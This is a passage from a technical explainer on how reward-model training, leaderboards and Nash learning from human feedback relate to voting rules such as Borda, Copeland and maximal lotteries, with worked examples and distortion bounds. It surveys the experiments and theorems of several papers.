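Σ w(j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ w(j) P(i,j), summed over all responses j.

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for i, and the right side is the weighted Borda score of i. The predicted average uses the same weights and opponents for every response and increases with r(i), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher weighted Borda score.

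Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which the Condorcet, Borda and Copeland winners are the same. Halpern and colleagues credit Lowell Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the version closest to the one above, which holds for any win rates.

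*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF. It studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeler is. Its loss includes a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite when some response always wins and doesn't change their order.

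### Fitting the five-voter example

If each pair comes up equally often, the fitted rewards for the five-voter example are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. (Only differences matter, so we can set A's reward to 0.) The model gets each option's average win rate exactly right, but every individual contest wrong:

| Contest | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 60% | 42% |
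| **A against C** | 60% | 78% |
| **B against C** | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of their comparisons. Matching A's results would require equal rewards for B and C, each 0.41 below A's, but B always beats C, which would require B's reward to be infinitely far above C's. The best fit is a compromise that puts B above A and C well below both.

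This happens even though some rewards agree with every majority, such as 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, such a reward exists whenever there is no cycle. But the Bradley–Terry fit minimizes errors in predicted probabilities, not the number of majorities it gets backwards.

How often the tuned language model gives B depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Halpern and colleagues, ideal tuning makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C a third of the time each. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. With β = 10, it gives B more than 95% of the time. The starting model also matters. Tuning with β = 10 multiplies the odds of B against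 A by only about 21, so a model that began by giving A 30 times as often as B would still give A more often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers, like voters in a Borda election, can gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Majority labels make it Copeland

Developers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's labels as noise. Each pair then has a win rate of 1 or 0 in the training data, so an option's average win rate is its Copeland score, the share of opponents it beats.

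In the five-voter example, A now gets the highest reward. The same five people's preferences produce different winners depending on whether the developers take a majority vote before fitting the reward model.

Without a penalty on large rewards, this second fit has no finite solution, because larger rewards always bring the predicted probability of a guaranteed win closer to 1. With the penalty in Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss set to 0.01, the rewards are about 2.57 for A, 0 for B and −2.57 for C. The model now ranks A above B, as the majority does, but it predicts that A beats B 93% of the time, when only 60% of the voters prefer A.

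The number of labels per comparison also affects which option gets the highest reward. Suppose each comparison goes to three labelers drawn at random from a large population with the same opinions as the five voters. The majority of the three prefers A to B 64.8% of the time, and A to C equally often, while B always beats C. B's average win rate is 67.6% and A's is 64.8%, so B still gets the higher reward. With five random labelers per comparison, A wins each of its contests 68.3% of the time and overtakes B, whose average falls to 65.9%. Collecting a single label per comparison gives the ordinary Borda result, however many comparisons there are.

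Training a reward model on majority labels has the usual drawbacks of choosing the Copeland winner. In the five-option example, the model gives A the highest reward even though A loses heavily to E, while an ordinary fit would put B first.

### The pool and near-copies

Because the fit uses weighted Borda scores, the make-up of the pool can also change the winner, as in the five-voter example when C's share falls below 0.2. This matters in practice because the pool usually comes from a language model, which may produce one answer in dozens of slightly different wordings and another only once. How often each answer appears then affects the rewards, even if no labeler cares about the wording.

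Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method places every response in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the pool, so near-copies split a share between them. The developers then multiply each pair's contribution to the loss by the weights of both responses and add a weighted penalty on large rewards.

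For example, suppose the space is a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0.1, B at 0.3 and C at 0.9. The boundaries halfway between neighbours are at 0.2 and 0.6, so the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If a copy of C is added at 0.92, C's weight falls to 0.31 and the copy gets 0.09, so their combined weight is still 0.4. B stays ahead of A however many copies of C are added near the same point.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that near-copies have little effect on the rewards under this method, as long as win rates change smoothly across the space. But the rewards still depend on where the responses are in that space. If another way of measuring similarity put A at 0.3, B at 0.7 and C at 1, C's weight would be only 0.15 and A would come first. Developers who use the method don't have to find and remove copies, but they do have to choose how to measure similarity.

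### Leaderboards

The same theorem applies to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to people's choices between their answers. If every pair of models is compared equally often, this ranks them by Borda score, so the top model has the highest average win rate against the others. That model may lose head to head to a lower-ranked one, and adding weak models can change the order of the strong ones.

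If voters compare some pairs more often than others, the fit may not follow Borda scores. In the five-voter example, A comes first if voters compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs, and ties with B at exactly twice as often. So with the same voters, a leaderboard that mostly matches strong models with one another can have a different winner from one that matches all pairs equally often.

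### Aiming at head-to-head wins

A *maximal lottery* is the random choice that no other random choice beats on average. It has at least an even chance of beating any single option. If there is a Condorcet winner, only the lottery that always chooses it meets this condition, because any lottery that sometimes chose another option would win less than half the time against the Condorcet winner. In the five-voter example, the maximal lottery always chooses A.

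If there is no Condorcet winner and no two options tie, every option loses to some other, so a maximal lottery has to mix options. It must mix at least three, because a mix of only two would win less than half the time against the stronger of them.

In a three-way cycle, the lottery chooses each option with probability proportional to the gap between 0.5 and the win probability in the contest between the other two. In the earlier example, A beats B with probability 0.51, B beats C with probability 0.6 and C always beats A. The gaps are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so the lottery chooses A about 16% of the time, B 82% and C 2%. C is the Borda winner and would get the highest reward from a Bradley–Terry fit, but the lottery hardly ever chooses it. C's average is high only because it always beats A, and it loses to B more often than not.

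*Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, instead of giving each response a single reward. They then train the language model to produce responses that beat those of an opponent, often a version of itself. The goal is an equilibrium, where neither side can improve its chances of winning by changing its responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

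Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties and the penalty for departing from the starting model is negligible, Nash learning settles on one response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In practice developers keep a penalty, so the tuned model may still give responses that the starting model favoured, even if a majority prefers something else.

Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the total share that a maximal lottery gives it, but adding a near-copy can change the lottery, because a slim majority is enough to decide a comparison. If 50.1% of people prefer a reworded version of the Condorcet winner to the original, and the reworded version also beats every other response, the lottery moves all its probability from the original to the reworded version. This hardly matters if the two responses say the same thing.

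It matters more when a narrow majority decides between two quite different answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that with two options and a negligible penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the majority's choice. If support for an answer falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the model switches from always giving that answer to never giving it.

Kim and colleagues want the model to give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't always determine these first-choice shares, because two groups of voters with different shares can produce the same preference matrix. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a mixture of answers close to them.

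For the five voters, the comparisons happen to be enough to determine each option's share of first choices. Anyone who ranks an option first prefers it to every other, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate. That limits A to 60%, B to 40% and C to 0. These limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit. A model that followed these shares would output A 60% of the time and B 40%, whereas a fully tuned RLHF model would always output B and a model trained with Nash learning would always output A.

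### Two sets of experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, with blue, red and green standing for A, B and C. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons, drawing two colours and a random member of an imaginary population for each comparison. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimization, a method related to Nash learning.

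| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five-voter example | Almost always B | Almost always A |
| The same voters without C | Almost always A | Almost always A |
| Three-way cycle | Always one colour, C in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so the choice of C came from chance differences in the data or the training. The experiment shows that the theory can predict the result of actual training when there are about 680 comparisons per pair. But the task had only three possible answers, and the researchers generated the preferences themselves. With real prompts, a reward model is trained on only a few of the possible responses and has to estimate how people would judge the rest.

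Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) also began with an artificial test. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 was always worth a. An option a above 0.8 was worth 2a half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a coin toss the reward model couldn't see, so its average value was also a. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values. Calculated from its definition, the Borda score rises to 0.9 just below a = 0.8, drops to 0.45 just above it, and reaches only 0.55 at a = 1. An option with an average value of 1 therefore has the same Borda score as one worth 0.45, because the score doesn't depend on the size of a win.

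They then used a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. In half of the comparisons, labelers had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. On "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick an assistant into misbehaving, they checked how often each model ranked a harmful response above a safe one. They also checked how often each model agreed with labelers about which response was more helpful.

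| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, using a cautious estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of possible values for each response and scored the response by the bottom 1% of that range. This penalizes responses on which the two kinds of label conflict. The method roughly halved the rate of harmful choices and slightly reduced accuracy on helpfulness.

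The artificial test is better evidence for the Borda theorem than the second experiment. In the second experiment, the combined model falls between the other two, but almost any way of averaging the labels would produce that result, and the researchers didn't calculate Borda scores for the responses. The figures also date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are.

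### When the reward can't be arbitrary

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any reward, independently of the others. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, and changing the reward for one response changes the rewards for others. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can reverse a preference that every labeler shares.

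This can't happen with ranked ballots and unrestricted rewards, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. It can happen when rewards are weighted sums of features, as in the following example. Two voters value a response by the sum of its two features, and a third by the negative of the first feature. The voters compare every pair of four responses, two of which, S and S′, are nearly identical.

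| Response | Features | Value to the first two voters | Value to the third voter | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q** | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| **R** | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **S′** | −0.01, 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.0009 |

All three voters prefer S′ to S, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives S the higher reward. It sets the weights on the two features to about 0.33 and 0.21, mostly to match the disputed comparisons among Q, R and S, where the features differ a lot. S and S′ are so similar that getting their order right would hardly improve the fit.

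The error in this pair is tiny, and nobody would notice if a tuned model slightly preferred S to S′. But the same weights apply to responses that are much further apart. For example, a new response might have features −10 and 11. All three voters would prefer it to S, but its reward is about −0.93, so the model predicts that it would beat S only 28% of the time.

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report a wrong value in the original proof but say that correcting it establishes the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the construction also produces a ranking that disagrees with the majorities, even though some weighted sum of the features would agree with all of them.

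Switching to majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, any method that uses only the majority winner of each comparison must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. A majority label is the same whether the preference is unanimous or narrow, so the method can't give unanimous preferences priority.

A different method fills the ranking one place at a time. For each place, it tries the remaining responses from the highest Copeland score down and takes the first that some weighted sum of the features can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking also agrees with every majority preference when some weighted sum can. But the method assumes that each voter's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. Otherwise, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference,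 and the method may return no ranking.

More flexible rewards don't guarantee agreement with unanimous preferences either. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, as long as their parameters stay within certain bounds. The paper's example for polynomials of degree d has d(d+1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Because the example needs more responses as the reward becomes more flexible, the theorem doesn't show that a large network would fail on any particular set of responses.

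Hollender and Kraiczy also looked at changing the data. In the example above, the fit goes wrong because comparisons between options with very different features dominate it. If the feature differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, though it can still disagree with the majorities. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but developers could get closer by choosing or reweighting pairs.

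Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often these reversals occur in real data. They used groups of five people who had each ranked four statements written by a language model. For each trial they combined 500 groups and described every statement with 768 features. A Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which searches for feature weights that violate as few of these preferences as possible, cut the two rates to 0.4% and 1.7%.

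The 2.2% is clearer evidence of a problem with restricted rewards, because an unrestricted fit would have reversed no unanimous preference. Some of the 22.7% may simply be cases where the Borda and majority rankings differ. Both figures also come from the same preferences used for fitting, so they don't show how well either method would predict people's views of new statements.

Adding features lets a reward model distinguish more responses, but it can't remove a cycle in people's preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and falls as the features become more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single set of rewards can match, and tends to rise because distinguishing more responses exposes more cycles. In tests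 with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

More detailed features don't make the best possible fit worse, because a reward model can always ignore the extra detail. If the total error rises, the cause must be something else, such as limited data or imperfect training. In Dong and colleagues' example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the best fit gives all three the same reward. It does the same if the features distinguish all three, because their Borda scores are equal. The total error is the same in both cases, but it comes entirely from the missing detail in the first case and entirely from the cycle in the second.

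## When the task rewards average benefit

Sometimes the goal is to make the people affected as well off as possible on average, rather than to find any of the three winners. A person's *utility* for an option is a number that measures how much they benefit from it. Ballots and comparisons show which options people prefer but not by how much, so they may not determine which option has the highest average utility.

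In the five-voter example, the same ballots fit opposite answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** each of the three A-B-C voters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the two B-C-A voters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 4.7 | 1 |
| **Case 2:** each of the three A-B-C voters | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the two B-C-A voters | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

B is best in the first case and A in the second. No rule that sees only the ballots can be right in both.

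Suppose we give everyone the same scale, with 1 for their favourite and 0 for their last choice. A's total is then 3, and B's is 2 + 3v, where v is the value that A's supporters place on B. B is better if v is above 1/3. The Borda rule in effect sets v to 1/2, which may be wrong.

### Distortion

*Distortion* measures how far the average utility of a rule's pick can fall short of the best achievable. For any given utilities, the shortfall is expressed as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option the rule picks. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, so a perfect rule has a distortion of 1. Choosing A in the first case gives a ratio of 4.7/3, or 1.57, and choosing B in the second gives 3/0.7, or 4.29.

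If utilities can be any positive numbers, the ratio has no limit, because the chosen option's supporters may care very little about the result. Researchers therefore often assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. Even then, an option can win by all three definitions and have no value to anyone. Suppose three voters rank four options A-B-C-D, C-B-D-A and D-B-A-C. B beats each of the others by two votes to one and also has the most Borda points. But if each voter values only their first choice, B has a total utility of zero.

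Electing the option with the most first choices avoids this. With K options, at least 1/K of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/K or more, so its average utility is at least 1/K². No option's average can exceed 1, so the best option's average is at most K² times the winner's. Alipour and Goyal (2026) report in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that no rule that picks a single option without randomizing can guarantee a ratio of lower order than K². They find it odd that this measure favours a rule that ignores most of the ballot and lets similar candidates split the vote.

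Counting first choices can also miss a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example where the voters are three questions put to a language model and the options are strategies for answering them. The model can't tell the questions apart, so it has to use one strategy for all three. Suppose strategy A has utility 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, B has 0, 0 and 1, and C has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. A has the most first choices, beats both other strategies and has 4 Borda points to C's 3, but C has a higher total utility, 2.3 compared with A's 2.

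Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that careful reasoning is like strategy C, because it helps on hard questions but looks like wasted effort on easy ones. For each of 50 problems, they paired two correct answers, only one of which reconsidered earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeler, usually chose the more direct answer. This supports only part of the argument, because the direct answer may have been better when both were correct, and the test didn't measure how training on these choices would affect accuracy.

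### When costs are distances

In the other main setting, voters and options are points in a space, and each voter wants an option as close as possible. A town choosing a site for a library is a simple case. Distortion is now the average distance to the chosen option divided by the smallest average distance that any option achieves. A route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one, which limits how bad a popular option can be.

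Suppose a share q of voters prefers option w to the best option o, and let D be the distance between the two. Everyone who prefers w is at least D/2 away from o, so the average distance to o is at least qD/2. Choosing w instead of o adds no distance for these voters and at most D for each of the others, so the average rises by at most (1 − q)D. The ratio is therefore at most

1 + (1 − q)D / (qD/2) = 2/q − 1.

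A Condorcet winner has q of at least 1/2, so its ratio is at most 3. No rule that always picks a single option can guarantee a lower ratio. If two options a distance D apart split the vote evenly, half the voters may be located at the option the rule rejects, and the other half midway between the two. The voters' average distance is then 0.75D to the chosen option and 0.25D to the other, a ratio of 3.

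The Borda winner may have far less support against the best option, since, as we saw earlier, it can win with barely more than 1/K of voters preferring it. This gives a limit of 2K − 1 on the ratio of their average distances from voters. Borda can come arbitrarily close to this limit when the best option, c, is at 0 on a line, the Borda winner, b, is at 1, and the remaining options are just beyond b. Slightly less than (K−1)/K of the voters are at 0, and the rest are just past the halfway point between c and b. The first group ranks c first and b second, while the second ranks b first and c last, so b wins. With ten options, the average distance is about 0.95 to b and 0.05 to c, a ratio of about 19.

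For Copeland, Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues proved in 2015 that the distortion is at most 5, however many options there are. A Copeland winner belongs to the uncovered set, so it either beats the best option or beats another option that does. In the second case, applying the limit of 3 twice would give a limit of 9. But the two steps can't both be as bad as possible, and tracking the same voters through both lowers the limit to 5.

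The following example comes close to that limit. Option y is at −1, o is at 0 and w is at 1. Of the voters, 49% are at 0 and rank o-w-y, and another 49% are at −1/2 and rank y-o-w. The remaining 2% are at distance 1 from all three options and rank w-y-o. (The setting allows any distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, even though no point on a map has these.) w beats y and y beats o, each with 51% of the vote, while o beats w with 98%, so all three are Copeland winners. If the tie-break picks w, the average distance is 1.245, compared with 0.265 for o, a ratio of 4.7.

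Other rules have lower distortion. Plurality Veto gives each option a point for every first choice, and voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite option that still has points. Plurality Veto has a distortion of 3, the lowest possible without randomizing. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) cites a randomized rule with a distortion of at most 2.75 and a proof that no randomized rule can go below 2.11.

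### Noisy votes

In Goyal and Sarmasarkar's model, voters sometimes rank the farther of two options higher, especially when the two are almost equally far away. The probability of this mistake depends on the ratio of the two distances raised to a power θ. With θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from y as from x ranks x higher with probability 4/5.

Copeland's distortion is then at most 2. Borda's grows in proportion to K^(1−2/θ) if θ is above 2, and otherwise stays below a constant. In the example where Borda did badly, the voters near the halfway point would now choose between b and c almost at random instead of all ranking b first and c last, so c would win. Noise makes some other rules worse. Choosing a random voter's favourite has a distortion of 3 without noise, but with θ = 2 its distortion grows at least as fast as √K.

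Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study noise with utilities instead of distances. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the logistic function and β measures how sharply choices follow utilities. This is a Bradley–Terry model for each person, not one shared by everybody. With β = 4.6, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99% of the time.

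Noise can help because people are less consistent about weak preferences, so win rates contain some information about how strong preferences are. In a large population with the same utilities as the five voters, in the same proportions, and with β set to 4.6, all three definitions now give the right answer in both cases. A beats B only 37% of the time in the first case, and B is the winner. In the second case, A beats B 70% of the time and is the winner.

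But win rates still give weak preferences too much weight. Someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x with a probability that is 0.49 above an even chance. Someone who prefers y by only 0.01 chooses it with a probability about 0.0115 above an even chance. It therefore takes about 43 people with the weak preference to balance one with the strong preference, although it would take 100 to match that person's utility. An option that wins at least half of its comparisons with another may therefore have a lower average utility, by a factor of up to about 100/43, or 2.3. The exact limit, which we can call M, is

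M = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

A maximal lottery has at least an even chance against the best option, so its distortion is at most M. For Copeland, there may again be a third option between the winner and the best option, and applying the limit twice gives M². Gölz and colleagues also proved a limit of M² for Borda. Alipour and Goyal reduced the limit to 2M for both rules, which is an improvement when M is above 2, or β is above about 3.8.

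| Rule | Distortion for large β | Distortion with β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximal lottery** | About β/2 | About 2.3 |
| **Borda** | About β | Between 3.15 and 4.69 |
| **Copeland** | About β | At most 4.69 |

Unlike in the distance setting, Borda's upper limit is the same as Copeland's and doesn't grow with the number of options. Alipour and Goyal also proved that any non-random rule that uses only rounded margins has a distortion of at least about 0.625β when β is large. They leave open how well the best non-random rule can do.

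All these limits rise as people become more reliable. When β is close to 0, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so an option's Borda score rises in proportion to its average utility, and the Borda winner is the best option. But every win rate is then close to 1/2, so finding the winner takes a very large number of comparisons. When β is very large, people nearly always choose the option they prefer, so their choices give little information about how strongly they prefer it.

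The guarantees also depend on the form of the noise. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi considered people who choose x over y with probability u(x)/(u(x) + u(y)). In their model of training, the distortion of any method grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. Another weakness, noted by Alipour and Goyal, is that choices depend on differences in utility while distortion depends on ratios. If everybody values x at 0.02 and y at 0.01, y is only half as good but still wins almost 49% of comparisons.

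### What one comparison per person can't reveal

Gölz and colleagues proved that when there are many options and each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below M, however many people take part. Suppose 2.3% of people value option a at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 97.7% value a at 0 and every other option at 0.01. With β = 4.6, a wins exactly half of its comparisons with each other option. The other options also tie with one another.

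All the data are therefore fair coin tosses, and they would look the same if a different option had a's role. A rule can only guess which option has the highest average utility. With 100 options, it has one chance in 100 of guessing right, so it almost always picks an option whose average utility is 0.0098, while a's is 0.0229.

With two comparisons per person, a rule could in principle identify option a, because people who choose it over one option are slightly more likely than other people to choose it over a second. If each person's two answers are independent given their utilities, option a wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for any other option.

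Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries can't use this clue, because they depend only on win rates. Asking each person more questions therefore doesn't help unless the rule also changes. If everyone in the larger group valued the other options at slightly more than 0.01, option a would lose to all of them and become the Condorcet loser, although its average utility would still be the highest. A rule that hardly ever picks a Condorcet loser would then almost always reject option a, so its distortion can't be below M however many comparisons each person makes.

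### Staying close to a starting model

Standard reward-model training chooses the Borda winner when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the limits for Borda apply. Gölz and colleagues show that with the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in β. The reward may depend mostly on comparisons with responses that the penalty largely prevents the tuned model from giving.

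For example, set β to 10 and suppose one person in 2,200 values response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility of a is 220 times that of b, and a beats b 73% of the time. But b beats c 0.050% of the time, while a beats c only 0.035% of the time. Most people choose c over either of them almost every time, so b's lead over a in these comparisons comes from the few people who value b. If more than about 99.94% of the responses in the pool are c, b gets a higher reward than a.

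This would do no harm if the tuned model could give c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model gives a and b equally often and c almost never. The penalty rules out giving c often but still allows a large shift between a and b, and training shifts the model towards b. Nash learning compares the model only with others that are just as close to the starting point, so it compares a with b directly and favours a. Its distortion is still at most M, which is about 5 here.

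This example requires the pool of comparisons to differ greatly from what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can perform when the two match.

If the developers choose which pairs to compare instead of drawing both responses independently, there may be no limit, even for a fixed β. A chain of twelve responses shows how this can happen. With β = 4.6, suppose 10% of people value the first response at 0, the second at 1, and the next ten at 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0. Everyone else values all twelve at 0. If labelers compare only neighbours in the chain, the step from 0 to 1 adds about 0.20 to the fitted reward, but the ten steps down subtract a total of 0.45. The last response therefore gets a lower reward than the first, although everyone values both at 0.

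Suppose the pattern repeats 20 times and is followed by one final response that everyone values at 1. The repetitions together lower the reward by 5.1 and the final step raises it by only 4.6, so the worthless first response has a higher reward than the last. If the starting model produces only these two responses, training favours the worthless one. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for leaderboards that match new and highly ranked models more often than others.

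### Groups within the population

Average benefit can be high even when some groups of users do poorly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a service that knows something about its users and can answer them differently. One person may belong to several groups but can get only one mixture of answers.

The algorithm Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) searches for a policy that no fixed mixture of answers beats on average within any group. The argument for maximal lotteries then applies to each group separately. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most M, even if each person makes only one comparison. The number of people needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

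If group membership gives the service no information about what people like, no method can guarantee distortion below M. But if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the model is allowed to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. Distortion for the whole population can even fall below 1, because it compares the policy with the best single mixture for everybody. If half of users value only x and the other half only y, any single mixture of x and y has an average utility of 1/2, while giving each half its favourite has an average of 1.

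Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured the results using other people's ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. The comparisons were simulated, so the test shows what knowing the groups can add, but not whether real choices fit the model.

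### Asking for more information

Asking a different kind of question can reveal more than collecting more answers to the same one. If a large population is evenly split between x and y, one comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or two halves strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues survey methods that can tell these cases apart. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the population's mix of preferences, if utilities are weighted sums of known features and some further conditions hold. Asking people to pick the best of three options can also work, as can recording how long they take to answer, since response times contain information about the strength of a preference.

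Knowing the mix of preferences also lets a developer pursue goals other than the highest average. An option worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but a developer may prefer the first because nobody does badly.

People can also report directly how strongly they prefer one option to another. Goyal and Sarmasarkar cite a result that, in the distance setting, non-random rules can achieve a distortion of 2 if voters report how many times farther one option is than another, compared with 3 from rankings alone. With utilities that add up to 1 and no noise, rules that use only rankings can't guarantee a distortion below the order of √K, even if they randomize. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a method that reduces this to a constant by asking each voter for a numerical value about (log K)² times.

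A simpler approach is to ask which options are worth more than some threshold. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) shows that with t thresholds, the best possible distortion for a randomized rule that picks one option is of order K^(1/(t+1)). With 100 options, ignoring constants, this is 10 for one threshold, 4.6 for two and 3.2 for three. In the worst case, one threshold is roughly as informative as a full ranking, and most of the improvement between one threshold and three comes from adding the second.

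Knowing what utilities depend on can help without extra questions. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes utilities are weighted sums of known features and obtains limits that depend on the number of features, not the number of options. Adding copies of a response therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Asking people directly how strong their preferences are brings back the usual problems with scores. The guarantees for thresholds and numerical values assume that the answers are accurate and that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's.
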